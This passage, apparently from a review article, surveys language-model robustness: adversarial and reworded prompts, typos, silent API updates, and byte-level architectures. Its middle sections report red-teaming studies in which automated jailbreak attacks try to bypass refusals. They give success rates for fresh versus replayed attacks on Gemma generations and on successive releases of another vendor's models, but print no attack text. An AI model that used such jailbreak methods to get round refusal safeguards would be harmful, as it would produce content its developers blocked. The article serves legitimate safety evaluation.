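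The results with demonstrations support the same conclusion. When only the instruction was adversarial, adding three demonstrations cut the November release's relative degradation on SST-2 from 79.4% to 7.6%, and the June release's from 36.7% to 0.9%. Apparently, a model with three examples of the right format doesn't need a clean instruction. Demonstrations helped much less when the questions were adversarial. The June release lost 36.1% of its accuracy with demonstrations and 38.5% without them.

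Whether the January 2024 release was more robust than the June 2023 release depends on the prompt. Without demonstrations, the newer release lost a smaller share of its accuracy in 10 of 15 comparisons. With demonstrations, the older release did better in 21 of the 28 comparisons on the four tasks in the table, although the paper's text says 16. On SST-2, the newer release had lower clean accuracy (74.2% against 87.4%). With adversarial questions and no demonstrations, both were about 53–54% accurate, so the newer release's smaller relative loss did not mean more correct answers.

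The June 2023 release of GPT-4 had a smaller relative degradation than the GPT-3.5 release of the same month on all four tasks. Later GPT-4 releases improved little, and GPT-4 Turbo was clearly worse on SST-2 and MNLI, though it did better than the others on QNLI. The three GPT-4o releases were nearly identical. Each test ran three times on the same questions, so differences of a point or two could easily disappear with a different set.

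These comparisons can't show what caused a change in robustness, because releases differ in several ways at once and OpenAI does not publish enough detail to separate their effects.

### Scoring problems with Llama and Qwen

On SST-2, adversarial questions reduced the accuracy of all ten GPT releases by 26% to 46% in relative terms when the prompt had no demonstrations. The same questions raised the accuracy of all 23 Llama and Qwen models by 9% to 55%, so they are not a useful test of those models' robustness.

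The size of the increase limits how high the clean scores could have been. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose by 55.2% relative to its clean accuracy, and since accuracy cannot exceed 100%, its clean accuracy was at most 1/1.552, or 64%. A fine-tuned BERT gets about 92% on the same dataset. On QNLI, Llama-3-70B-Instruct's accuracy with three adversarial demonstrations, an adversarial instruction and an adversarial question was 7.3 times its clean accuracy, so it answered at most 14% of the clean questions correctly. Random guessing would again get about half right.

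The scoring probably counted many correct answers as wrong, since these models are unlikely to be so bad at such simple tasks. Liu and colleagues report that Llama models often conveyed the right meaning on QNLI without producing the exact label, and that one label, "not_entailment", breaks into five tokens. They describe a similar difficulty with Qwen. In a separate experiment, Qwen2-7B scored 1.9% on RTE and 5.3% on QNLI, which makes sense only if the scoring rejected most of its answers.

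RTE has another problem, which also affects GPT. On adversarial questions, different versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 repeatedly show the same relative degradation of 19.7%, while many Llama versions show exactly −24.6%. A model that gives the same answer to every question would produce this pattern. If that answer is correct for a share a of the clean questions and a share b of the adversarial ones, the model's relative degradation is 1 − b/a regardless of the attack. The repeated values therefore probably reflect the balance of labels in the two datasets.

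MNLI looks more usable, since Qwen2-7B scored 57.7% on it and guessing among three answers would give about 33%. When both the instruction and the question were adversarial, the loss for the 72-billion-parameter models fell from 6.3% for Qwen1.5 to 3.3% for Qwen2 and 0.4% for Qwen2.5. The 32-billion-parameter models show no such trend. Qwen1.5 lost 5.0%, Qwen2.5 gained 7.1% and Qwen3 lost 5.4%. These results are consistent with the claim that newer versions are not reliably more robust, but they are weak evidence for any claim about the Llama or Qwen family as a whole.

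The newest of the 33 models is Qwen3, released in April 2025. Its successor, Qwen3.5, came out in February and March 2026, according to *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026).

### Resisting harmful requests and classifying text correctly

Liu and colleagues also measured how often each model refused harmful requests under automated attacks designed to bypass its refusals. Of the three GPT-3.5 releases, the November 2023 one did worst on classification but refused most often. It refused 36% to 56% of the time across three attacks, compared with 14% to 29% for the June release and 23% to 29% for the January one.

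They suspect that safety measures introduced in November caused the decline in classification. To test this, they fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on about 20,000 examples of safe behaviour. Its refusal rates under attack rose from 14–17% to 44–91%, while its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 52.2% on SST-2 and from 57.7% to 38.3% on MNLI. Crude safety training can evidently damage other abilities, but OpenAI would probably have mixed in other data to prevent this. The experiment also gives only one accuracy figure per task, so it cannot distinguish a loss of robustness from a general loss of accuracy.

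The trade-off appears to be avoidable. GPT-4o's refusal rate rose with each release under all three attacks, in one case from 21.9% to 45.6% and then 55.0%, while its misclassification scores barely changed. A developer's progress on refusals is therefore a poor guide to whether its models will misread reworded reviews more or less often.

In a third test, models chose between a correct answer and a plausible false one written by another model. GPT-4o's accuracy on factual questions rose with each release, from 70.5% to 74.0% to 80.8%, but its accuracy on summaries fell from 81.1% in the August release to 60.2% in the November release. Most Llama and Qwen scores were close to the 50% expected from guessing. The test has no clean version for comparison, so it measures how often a model picks the right answer, not how much accuracy it loses under a perturbation.

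### Weekly tests and silent updates

The model behind a name can also change. "gpt-3.5-turbo" is an alias that OpenAI can point to a different model at any time, while "gpt-3.5-turbo-0613" refers to one dated snapshot. Liu and colleagues call a move to a new version an "upgrade" and a smaller change within a version an "update". From 22 January 2024, they repeated the classification tests every week on the GPT-3.5 alias and on GPT-4.

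Between 12 and 19 February, the alias's results changed abruptly. Without demonstrations, clean accuracy and accuracy under attack both fell on SST-2, MNLI and QNLI, and both rose on QQP. With demonstrations, the changes were smaller. The cause, documented in OpenAI's release notes, was the alias's switch on 16 February from the June 2023 release to the January 2024 one. The switch could have altered the behaviour of software whose developers had changed nothing. GPT-4 still pointed to its June 2023 release, and its scores hardly moved, which suggests that the tests were stable enough from week to week to detect a real change.

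Other changes are harder to detect. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as one that materially affects a system's behaviour without public disclosure. Such an update may leave the model's weights unchanged but alter a hidden instruction, a safety filter or the rule that decides which model handles a request. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes version drift, where a provider changes how it delivers the same model, from product drift, where it replaces or removes the model behind a name.

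Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offered dated or otherwise versioned model names, but only five documented how to stay on a fixed snapshot, and only two published a central list of the snapshots their aliases pointed to. From May 2024, DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for several successive models. None of the nine published enough information for an outsider to verify that the model on sale was the one the company had evaluated. A robustness score for such a model needs at least a snapshot name and a test date, but readers still have to trust the provider.

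Outsiders can detect some unannounced updates cheaply. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent models the single letter "x", asked for one token and recorded the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These values vary slightly even when nothing has changed, so the method averages them over repeated requests and checks whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain. In hourly checks of 189 services over more than four months, the researchers found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on open-weight models. Although anyone can download the weights of these models, a company that hosts one can still change how it runs.

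The method cannot show whether a change affected robustness, and many services do not return log probabilities. Researchers could still use it as an alarm for when to repeat the more expensive tests. At OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1, hourly monitoring would cost about 14 cents a year.

### Fresh and replayed attacks on four Gemma generations

Liu and colleagues replayed all their classification attacks, so they could not measure how much more effective fresh attacks would have been. Mitra (2026), in *Cross-Generational Transfer of Adversarial Attacks Reveals Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment in LLMs*, compared replayed and fresh attacks on four generations of Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models. That study concerns refusals, not misclassification, so its rates may not carry over to wrong answers on ordinary questions. It defines success rate as the share of attacks that produced harmful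 content, which differs from the definition used for classification elsewhere in the field.

An automated search produced new attacks against each model, and Mitra then replayed them on the other three. The second version of the paper, from November 2026, corrects the first version's success criterion. The table gives the percentage of new attacks that succeeded under each criterion.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Harmful content (second version) | Any answer but a refusal (first version) |
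|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 7 | 21.3 | 59.4 |
| Gemma 2 | 9 | 19.0 | 45.5 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 | 33.7 | 68.7 |
| Gemma 4 | 31 | 12.3 | 33.9 |

Gemma 3 was the easiest to attack and Gemma 4 the hardest under both criteria. Replayed attacks succeeded far less often than fresh ones, between 1.4% and 7.9% of the time across all pairs of generations. On Gemma 3, replayed attacks succeeded 4.5% to 6.7% of the time, and fresh attacks were roughly five to seven times as effective.

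Replayed attacks alone would not have shown that Gemma 3 was less resistant than Gemma 1. Attacks from other generations succeeded 4.7% to 7.9% of the time on Gemma 1, about the same as on Gemma 3 or slightly more often, while fresh attacks succeeded 21.3% of the time on Gemma 1 and 33.7% on Gemma 3. The replayed attacks did correctly suggest that Gemma 4 was more resistant, with success rates of 1.4% to 2.8%.

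The first version mistakenly counted every answer that was not a refusal as a success, even if it was harmless. This overstated the success rate of fresh attacks by a factor of two to three and that of replayed attacks by a factor of 6 to 16. Presumably an attack made for one model often got another to answer, but not with anything harmful. Replay therefore looked much more informative than it was. On Gemma 3, attacks from other generations seemed to succeed about 45% of the time, not far below the 68.7% for fresh attacks.

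The ranking of the generations is less certain than the gap between fresh and replayed attacks. Mitra ran the search three times per model, each time with a different random seed, which determines the program's random choices. Attacks succeeded more often against Gemma 3 than against Gemma 2 or Gemma 4 with every seed. But with only three runs per model, there are 20 ways to divide the six results of any two models between them. If the models were equally robust, all three results for one would still be higher than all three for the other in 2 of those 20 cases. Even a perfect separation therefore gives a p-value of 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The first version reported a p-value of 0.030 for the difference between Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, while the second calls the result directional.

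More seeds would make the ranking more reliable but would not explain it, because the four models also differ in size and training. Gemma 3 was the first generation to accept images, and Mitra suggests that this change may have disrupted its safety training. But Gemma 4 accepts images too, and it had the lowest attack success rate of the four. The ranking is also uncertain because it relies on a small Llama model to classify answers as harmful. In a check of 52 responses in the first version, that model's harm ratings agreed only weakly with those of a larger Llama model.

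*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports a similar up-and-down pattern across three successive Anthropic releases. Attack success rates were 5.76% for Opus 4.8, 2.72% for Fable 5 and 8.19% for Fable 5.1, although a different model generated the attacks on Fable 5.1.

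## Current models tested with reworded and noisy questions

Most of the tests described so far used text that a program had altered to cause errors. Ordinary users' rewordings and typing errors are milder. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of rewording alone by giving 23 models both the original and reworded versions of three benchmarks. The models ranged from a Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters to a Qwen3 with 235 billion, and included GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

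MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions from school and university subjects. SQuAD contains questions whose answers appear in a Wikipedia paragraph. AMEGA has open-ended questions about 20 clinical cases, and an automatic grader marks the answers for each case out of 50.

For the first rewording, Llama-3.3-70B replaced words with synonyms. It was instructed to preserve the meaning and any technical terms and, on SQuAD, to leave the answer unchanged. For the second, a parser identified the grammatical changes each sentence allowed, such as turning active into passive, and Llama made one of them. The table shows the mean loss across the 23 models and how well each ranking was preserved.

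| Benchmark | Loss, synonyms | Loss, syntax | Rank correlation, synonyms | Rank correlation, syntax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (accuracy, %) | 7.72 | 1.64 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| SQuAD (F1) | 3.38 | 2.72 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| AMEGA (points out of 50) | 1.25 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

The rank correlation is Kendall's τ = (C − D) / (C + D), where C is the number of pairs of models that stay in the same order and D is the number that swap. The 23 models form 253 pairs, so a τ of 0.98 means two or three pairs swapped, and a τ of 0.87 means about 16 did.

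Kostić and colleagues conclude that leaderboards are unstable, but the MMLU ranking hardly changed, and some of the changes in other rankings were between models with nearly equal scores. After synonym substitution, GPT-4.1-Nano fell from 8th to 12th on SQuAD. On the score that the ranking seems to use, which gives partial credit for answers similar in meaning, the four models that overtook it had been at most 0.4 points behind, too little to justify choosing GPT-4.1-Nano over them.

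### Damaged technical terms

Kostić and colleagues concluded from the large difference between results on the synonym and syntax versions of MMLU that models rely more on familiar words than on grammar. One of their examples suggests another explanation. The question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The correct option is "Hierarchy of needs", the name of Maslow's theory. In the synonym version, it became "Ladder of necessities", and a wrong option, "Expectancy-value", became "Anticipation-benefit".

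A psychology student could probably still work out the answer, but would first have to recognise a well-known name that has been reworded, which makes the question harder than the original. Llama was instructed to keep technical terms but evidently did not do so here, and Kostić and colleagues report no human check of the rewritten questions. Making a question harder in this way is a milder form of the problem with automatic attacks that change the correct label.

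The SQuAD results fit this explanation. The rewording there left the answer text unchanged, and synonyms lowered scores only slightly more than syntactic changes did. The MMLU comparison is also uneven because some sentences allowed none of the syntactic changes and stayed the same, while the synonym version could alter almost any word.

Other studies found much smaller losses from rewording. In *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026) reworded the questions but not the answer options. They tested five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on the science questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Making a question conversational, more formal or more concise lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 1.8 points. These models scored only 32.6% on the original questions, so their accuracy had less room to fall than that of most of the 23.

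*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer comparison. It uses GPT-4o to paraphrase questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, by changing the words, by changing the grammar or with no set rule. It also makes other small changes to the questions. In a check of samples from both the paraphrases and the other changes, 99.8% of the altered questions kept all the crucial information. The table gives each model's loss in percentage points under the worst change of each kind, averaged over the benchmarks.

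| Model | Paraphrases | Typos, spacing and dropped words |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.38 | 6.49 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 5.66 | 9.32 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.49 | 7.54 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.18 | 9.27 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.88 | 7.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00 | 9.42 |

Llama-3.3-70B, which is in both studies, lost 9.3 points on MMLU with synonyms and 0.88 points with the worst of the three paraphrases. Romanou and colleagues suggest that a language model's paraphrase may be easier to read than the original, but this can't explain the difference because a language model also wrote the synonym versions. Much of the 7.72 points therefore probably comes from damaged terms. GPT-5 is the exception, and its loss of 5.66 points shows that a strong model can still be sensitive to careful rewording.

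### Whether larger models lose more

On MMLU, the correlation between a model's size (on a logarithmic scale) and how much performance it lost when synonyms were substituted was 0.84. Kostić and colleagues took this to mean that larger models are less robust on that benchmark. The correlation was negative on SQuAD (−0.47) and AMEGA (−0.67).

The MMLU result depends heavily on how far each model's clean accuracy was above guessing, which gives 25% with four options per question. Llama-3.2-1B started at 25.7% and lost 0.9 points, and the smallest Gemma started at 13.3% and gained 0.3, so it makes little sense to count either as robust. A fairer measure is the loss divided by the accuracy above guessing, or loss / (clean accuracy − 25). The last two columns below are calculated from the published scores.

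| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Loss (points) | Relative degradation (%) | Share of above-chance accuracy lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 38.8 | 2.7 | 7.0 | 19.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 57.2 | 5.7 | 10.0 | 17.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.5 | 9.5 | 12.4 | 18.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 58.0 | 7.0 | 12.1 | 21.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.4 | 9.3 | 11.6 | 16.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.0 | 9.7 | 14.7 | 23.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 85.5 | 9.4 | 11.0 | 15.5 |
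| GPT-OSS-20b | 81.4 | 9.6 | 11.8 | 17.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 86.1 | 9.7 | 11.3 | 15.9 |

GPT-OSS-120b lost more points than Llama-3.2-3B but a smaller share of the points it could lose. In the Gemma family, this share barely changed between 1 and 27 billion parameters, and in the other families the largest model did better than the smallest. These results contradict the claim that larger models are more fragile on MMLU.

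*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tests 41 models on sorting user requests and sets aside those that score close to random guessing, because their drops in performance are mostly noise. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) tests six models from two families on French text with small surface errors. The larger models in both families lost less accuracy, but the quality of their predicted probabilities did not always suffer less.

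### Wikipedia edits that had broken older models

A language model wrote the rewordings in both of those studies. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, instead used edits that people had made for their own reasons. They searched the edit histories of the Wikipedia articles behind SQuAD and replaced each paragraph with a later version if that version still contained the answer.

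On average, these edits lowered the F1 scores of sixteen encoders, including BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, by at most 1.5%. To see whether the few failures carried over to newer models, Wu and colleagues collected two sets of questions, of 234 and 442, on which the encoders had failed after an edit. The edits are natural noise, but because the questions were selected for having caused earlier models to fail, the test is similar to replaying an old attack on a new model.

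The newer models failed on some of the same questions. On the larger set, Flan-T5-base lost 13.83% of its F1 score, and Falcon-7B-Instruct lost 28.28% on a looser measure, which checks whether the reply contains a correct answer. GPT-4o lost 7.79% on the smaller set and 6.22% on the larger one.

Falcon's drop from 32.8% to 23.5% means little because both scores are below the 51% that a program would have scored by always replying "unanswerable". Of the 442 questions, 226 have no answer in the text.

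Wu and colleagues also asked people to check 210 of the encoders' failures, and 86% were still answerable. If the other 14% is typical of the smaller set, about 33 of its questions were unanswerable. GPT-4o's score on that set fell by about 17 questions, and no model's score fell by more than 14 percentage points. Unanswerable questions could therefore explain much of the loss, but probably not all of it, because the people checked a different selection of failures.

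Whether an edit caused an error depended mainly on where it was made. The sentence containing the answer was unchanged in 34.5% of the encoders' failures and in 71.5% of the cases where every encoder still succeeded. Many of the harmful edits improved the text. Copy-editing was the most common type, appearing in over 40% of the failures.

On DROP, where questions often require counting or arithmetic, thirteen newer models lost 22% on average. This figure is hard to interpret because an edit that corrects a number can change the right answer to such a question, and the human check did not cover DROP.

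### Typing errors and the newest models

Typing errors seem to reduce accuracy more than paraphrases do. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered one character or swapped two in 10% of the words of each question. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on GSM8K's maths problems fell from 84.5% to 70.6% with neighbouring-key errors, and to 56.9% with swaps of adjacent characters. Fillers such as "um" had almost no effect.

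They also tested GPT-5.4, one of the newest models with published results of this kind. With its reasoning mode off, its average over four benchmarks fell from 90.8% to 81.5% with wrong keys and to 85.8% with swaps. The older GPT-4o's average fell from 87.8% to 79.8% and 81.8%, respectively. GPT-5.4 was more accurate throughout, but its accuracy fell by about as much. These tests used only 100 questions per benchmark, so a difference of a point or two between the models could be chance.

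Some of these typing errors changed the question itself, because Zhu and colleagues did not protect digits, so a swap could turn 48 into 84. When a swap hit a number, 77% of previously correct answers became wrong, compared with 33% when it did not. The tests in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* did protect numbers, and GSM8K accuracy fell by only 4.2 points with wrong keys and 1.9 with swaps. Protecting digits can't fully explain this smaller drop, because the 33% failure rate in Zhu and colleagues' tests is still high even though no numbers were changed. The two studies also used different models and amounts of noise. *perturber* (2026), which presents a shared tool for producing perturbations, notes that each team currently writes its own, so results from different studies are not directly comparable.

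The required answer format matters too. Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt PerturbAItions*, added a single irrelevant word, such as "banana", to the end of each question. When models had to answer with a single token, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell from 59.1% to 45.9%, while polite words such as "please" did no harm. When models could answer freely, which is much closer to how they respond in a chat, the effects were smaller and mostly not statistically significant.

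Models generally score well on texts rewritten in a different style. *aiXamine* (2026) includes a test with texts rewritten in styles such as those of Shakespeare, the Bible and tweets. Gemini 3 averaged 91.6%, GPT-5 89.5% and GPT-4o 87.0%. These scores are accuracies after rewriting, so the newer models may be better at the task without being more robust. There seem to be no published tests with reworded or noisy questions yet for later models such as GPT-6 and Gemini 4.

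Average accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers that cancel out. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), paraphrasing the short factual questions of SimpleQA lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy only from 38.3% to 37.4%, but the mismatch rate between its answers was 13.9%. Even without rewording, 7.5% of results changed when Hu, Segura and colleagues scored the same clean questions twice with random word choice turned off. Small numerical differences in how the computer processed the questions were enough to cause these changes. A study that counts every changed answer as a failure of robustness therefore needs a repeat run on the unchanged questions as a control.

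### From a changed word to a wrong answer

A typing error changes the tokens, and each layer of a Transformer then passes a slightly different set of vectors to the next. *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traced this process in four GPT-2 models and two small Qwen2.5 models. The test passages came from Wikipedia and included no questions, so the study measured the disturbance but not whether it led to wrong answers.

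They found that two perturbations can change a model's output by similar amounts but differ on another measure. In the smallest GPT-2, they replaced 30% of the tokens at random in one test and 30% of the words in another. The text the model then generated changed by almost the same amount, 0.58 and 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the average negative log-likelihood, which is higher when text is harder for the model to predict, rose from 3.9 to 8.6 with random tokens and to 7.4 with random words.

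Chan and colleagues also tested which parts of GPT-2 passed the damage on. Each attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. They ran the model on a perturbed text, replaced one head's output with its output on the clean text, and measured how much of the damage disappeared. Replacing the output of heads that tend to copy the tokens they attend to removed the most damage. Such heads would copy a wrong token as readily as a right one, which may explain the result, but the correlation does not prove that copying is the cause.

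In all six models, replacement tokens chosen by an attack did more damage than random replacements at the same positions.

Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, measured the disturbance layer by layer in five larger models. For each layer L, they averaged the vectors over all positions and calculated

D(L) = 1 − cos(h_clean, h_noisy)

which is zero when the two averages point in the same direction. In Phi-3.5 and Gemma-2-9B, the disturbance was large at first, but later layers removed between a fifth and three fifths of it. In Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, it started small and usually grew towards the output.

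Models of the second kind did not make more errors. Across three kinds of typing error on GSM8K, the final disturbance in Llama-3-8B was about five times that in Phi-3.5, yet Llama kept 87–90% of its correct answers, compared with only 60–72% for Phi.

A large shift can be harmless if the correct answer started far ahead or if the shift doesn't favour a wrong one. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4 31B. They rewrote each of 500 MMLU questions in six ways, such as changing the sentence structure or adding a distraction. The rewrites turned 8.1% of Qwen's correct answers into errors (193 of 2,394) and 7.2% of Gemma's (185 of 2,568).

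Three quantities predicted most of these failures. The first is the margin on the clean question, which is the model's score for the correct option minus its score for the best wrong one. The second is the distance between the clean and reworded versions inside the model at a chosen layer. The third is the gain, which is the distance a few layers later divided by the distance at the chosen layer. Given one rewrite that caused an error and one that did not, a formula using all three identified the harmful one 95% of the time for Qwen and 91% for Gemma. The clean margin alone was right 87% of the time for Qwen.

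The direction of the shift matters as well as its size. On a set of logical reading questions, the researchers moved Qwen's internal state at one layer from its state for the reworded version towards its state for the clean one. This corrected 16 of 37 errors. Random shifts of the same size corrected none in 148 attempts.

They also presented each of these questions with its answer options in four orders. Of the 32 rewrites that caused an error, 28 did so in only one order, and none did so in all four.

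## Models that read bytes instead of tokens

Typing errors did more damage than careful paraphrases in most of the tests above, and the tokenizer is an obvious possible cause. The most common kind, byte-pair encoding, starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the pair that occurs together most often in a large body of text. Frequent words therefore get their own token, while a misspelt word usually stays in pieces. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "doctor" misspelt as "doctro". The tokenizer of mBERT, a multilingual BERT, has a single token for "doctor" but splits the misspelling into "doc" and "tro". GPT-4o's tokenizer splits it into "doct" and "ro", and Llama 3.2's into "do", "ct" and "ro".

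The vectors for "do", "ct" and "ro" are not specific to medicine, so the later layers must recover the word from fragments that mostly occurred in other words.

Computers store text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. Each English letter takes one byte, and most characters outside the basic Latin alphabet take two or more. The word "doctor" is stored as 100, 111, 99, 116, 111, 114, and the misspelling "doctro" as 100, 111, 99, 116, 114, 111. A model that reads bytes directly therefore receives the first four numbers unchanged and the last two swapped.

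### ByT5, patches and learned chunks

Google's 2022 model ByT5 is a version of T5 that reads and writes bytes. It was more robust to noise than comparable token-based models but took a lot of computation to run, because the whole network had to process every byte. In *TokSuite*'s sample texts, an English word takes 4.4 bytes on average, compared with 1.1 to 1.8 tokens for the thirteen other tokenizers.

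Later designs group the bytes before the expensive part of the network processes them. Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Byte Latent Transformer*, cut the text wherever the next byte is hard to predict:

1. A small language model reads the text and gives a probability p(v) to each possible next byte v. Its uncertainty is the entropy, H = −Σ p(v) · log p(v), which is zero when the model is sure and high when many bytes seem possible.
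2. A new group, called a patch, starts wherever H exceeds a threshold. In another version, it starts wherever H has risen by more than a set amount since the previous byte.
3. A small encoder turns each patch into a vector, a large Transformer runs once per patch, and a small decoder turns the results back into bytes.

In a sentence about *Game of Thrones* that ends with "George R.R. Martin", the "G" is a patch by itself. The next patch starts at "e" and runs to the end of the name, because the rest is easy to guess. In the model that Pagnoni and colleagues tested on noisy text, patches average about 4.5 bytes, close to the Llama 3 average of 4.4 bytes per token.

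This model still depends partly on familiar spellings. At each position, its encoder also looks up learned vectors for the sequences of three to eight bytes that end there, and one wrong letter changes up to 33 of those sequences. A misspelling can presumably move the patch boundaries too, since the small model bases its predictions on the preceding letters.

H-Net, which Hwang, Wang and Gu introduced in 2025, learns where to cut as part of its training. An encoder produces a vector h for each byte, and a component called the router compares neighbouring vectors. Dang, Nakagawa and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model*, give the rule as

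p_t = ½ · (1 − cos(Q·h_{t−1}, K·h_t))

where Q and K are learned matrices. If p_t is above 0.5, a new chunk starts at byte t. An extra term in the training loss keeps the average chunk close to a target size, such as six bytes.

### Noise tests against Llama models

Pagnoni and colleagues tested their model on HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible of four continuations of a short text. They distorted the questions, the answers or both in five ways. All the models below have 8 billion parameters, and the scores are accuracy in per cent.

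| Text | Llama 3 design, 1 trillion tokens | Llama 3.1, 16 trillion tokens | Byte Latent Transformer, 1 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.1 | 80.7 | 80.6 |
| Capitals with a space after each letter | 45.6 | 61.3 | 57.9 |
| 10% of characters deleted | 53.8 | 57.3 | 58.2 |
| Random capitals | 55.3 | 65.0 | 65.7 |
| 20% of characters repeated | 57.0 | 61.5 | 66.6 |
| All capitals | 72.9 | 76.5 | 77.3 |
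| Average of the five distortions | 56.9 | 64.3 | 65.1 |

(Pagnoni and colleagues print 64.3 as the byte model's average, but its five scores average 65.1.)

The first and last models are similar in size and training data but differ in architecture. The byte model scored 8.2 points higher on distorted text. On HellaSwag, where guessing gives 25% accuracy, the byte model kept 72% of its accuracy above that level, while the token-based model kept 59%.

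However, Llama 3.1 kept 71% after training on sixteen times as much data, so more data seems to provide most of the robustness that reading bytes does, at least against this kind of noise. Pagnoni and colleagues argue that knowledge of characters is hard to get from data alone, based mainly on separate tasks such as spelling words and swapping letters. The byte model scored 54.1% on those tasks and Llama 3.1 scored 20.0%. But part of Llama 3.1's low score probably comes from the answer format, because it got 0% on two-option questions, where guessing would get about half right.

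Dang and colleagues compared H-Net with the Llama 3.2 design, training both from scratch on the same English web text. Their largest H-Net, with 1.3 billion parameters, averaged 31.6% on the same five distortions, and a Llama model with 1.5 billion averaged 27.7%. They call this a significant gap in robustness, though the scores are only 6.6 and 2.7 points above chance. On clean text the two models scored 54.9% and 49.0%, so H-Net kept 22% of its above-chance accuracy and Llama kept 11%. H-Net's biggest lead was on text in capitals, where it scored 39.7% against 29.6%. With characters deleted, which is closer to ordinary typing errors, it scored 28.7% against 26.6%.

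It is also hard to tell how well matched these two models are. H-Net had higher clean accuracy and needed fewer bits per byte (0.760 against 0.800), a measure of how well a model predicts new text. *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows that this measure depends on the tokenizer, though researchers often treat it as neutral. With two published tokenizers of the same vocabulary size, models that had learned nothing differed by 0.88 bits per byte. H-Net's lead of 0.04 is therefore weak evidence that it had learned more.

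### Converting a token model into a byte model

Training a byte model from scratch is expensive. *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (Bao, Leng and colleagues, 2026) instead converts Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B into H-Nets by distillation, which trains a student model to imitate a teacher.

In the first stage, the student's encoder learns to produce the teacher's vector for each token at that token's last byte. The student then learns to match the teacher's predictions, and finally to find the token boundaries by itself. At this point it reads bytes but still outputs tokens. The second stage replaces its output layer with modules that output bytes, and trains the model to predict the next byte.

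Bao and colleagues repeated the HellaSwag noise test after each stage. Their robustness score is the share of above-chance accuracy kept, in per cent.

| Model | Measure | Teacher | After stage 1 | After stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | Clean accuracy | 73.6 | 72.5 | 69.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | Noisy accuracy | 58.2 | 56.3 | 48.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | Robustness score | 68.3 | 65.8 | 53.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Clean accuracy | 73.8 | 72.9 | 71.2 |
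| Llama 3.2 3B | Noisy accuracy | 54.1 | 53.3 | 50.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Robustness score | 59.7 | 59.1 | 55.4 |

Neither student was more robust than its teacher at either stage, even though both students read bytes. One of the teachers, Meta's token model Llama 3.2 3B, kept 60% of its above-chance accuracy under the same kinds of noise, while Dang and colleagues' H-Net kept 22%. Llama is about twice the size of the H-Net and was trained on far more text.

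The students did no better partly because they had learned to cut the text just before each space. If every letter has a space after it, they cut at every letter, and if spaces are missing, they can't find the words. Bao and colleagues tried penalising cuts at spaces, which narrowed the gap between clean and noisy accuracy from 19.6 to 14.5 points, but only because clean accuracy fell from 72.9% to 58.5%. The robustness score also fell, from 59.1 to 56.9, although they describe the result as "noise-invariant".

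Bao and colleagues suggest that robustness dropped between the two stages because further fine-tuning made the boundaries more fragile. The new output modules are a more likely cause, judging by an intermediate result for Llama. The second stage begins by training only these modules, with the rest of the model frozen, and after that step the robustness score had fallen from 59.1 to 48.5, even though the part that cuts up the input had not changed. Training the whole model then raised the score to 55.4.

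Training on noisy text helped far more than reading bytes. Ten passes of training on distorted HellaSwag questions raised the token-based Llama's robustness score from 59.7 to 68.7 and the first-stage student's from 59.1 to 69.9. The test used the same five distortions as the training, so these gains may not carry over to other noise. The student had one clear advantage, on text in capitals with a space after each letter, where its accuracy rose from 48.8% to 56.1% while the token model's stayed at 46.6%.

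### The same model with fourteen tokenizers

All these comparisons change more than the tokenizer, because patches and chunks need extra components. Altıntaş and colleagues kept everything else as similar as they could. They trained fourteen models of about a billion parameters each, with the same Llama-style architecture, training settings and mix of English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi text. Any token that two tokenizers shared started with the same vector in both models. One of the fourteen models used ByT5's byte-level tokenizer, without patches or chunks.

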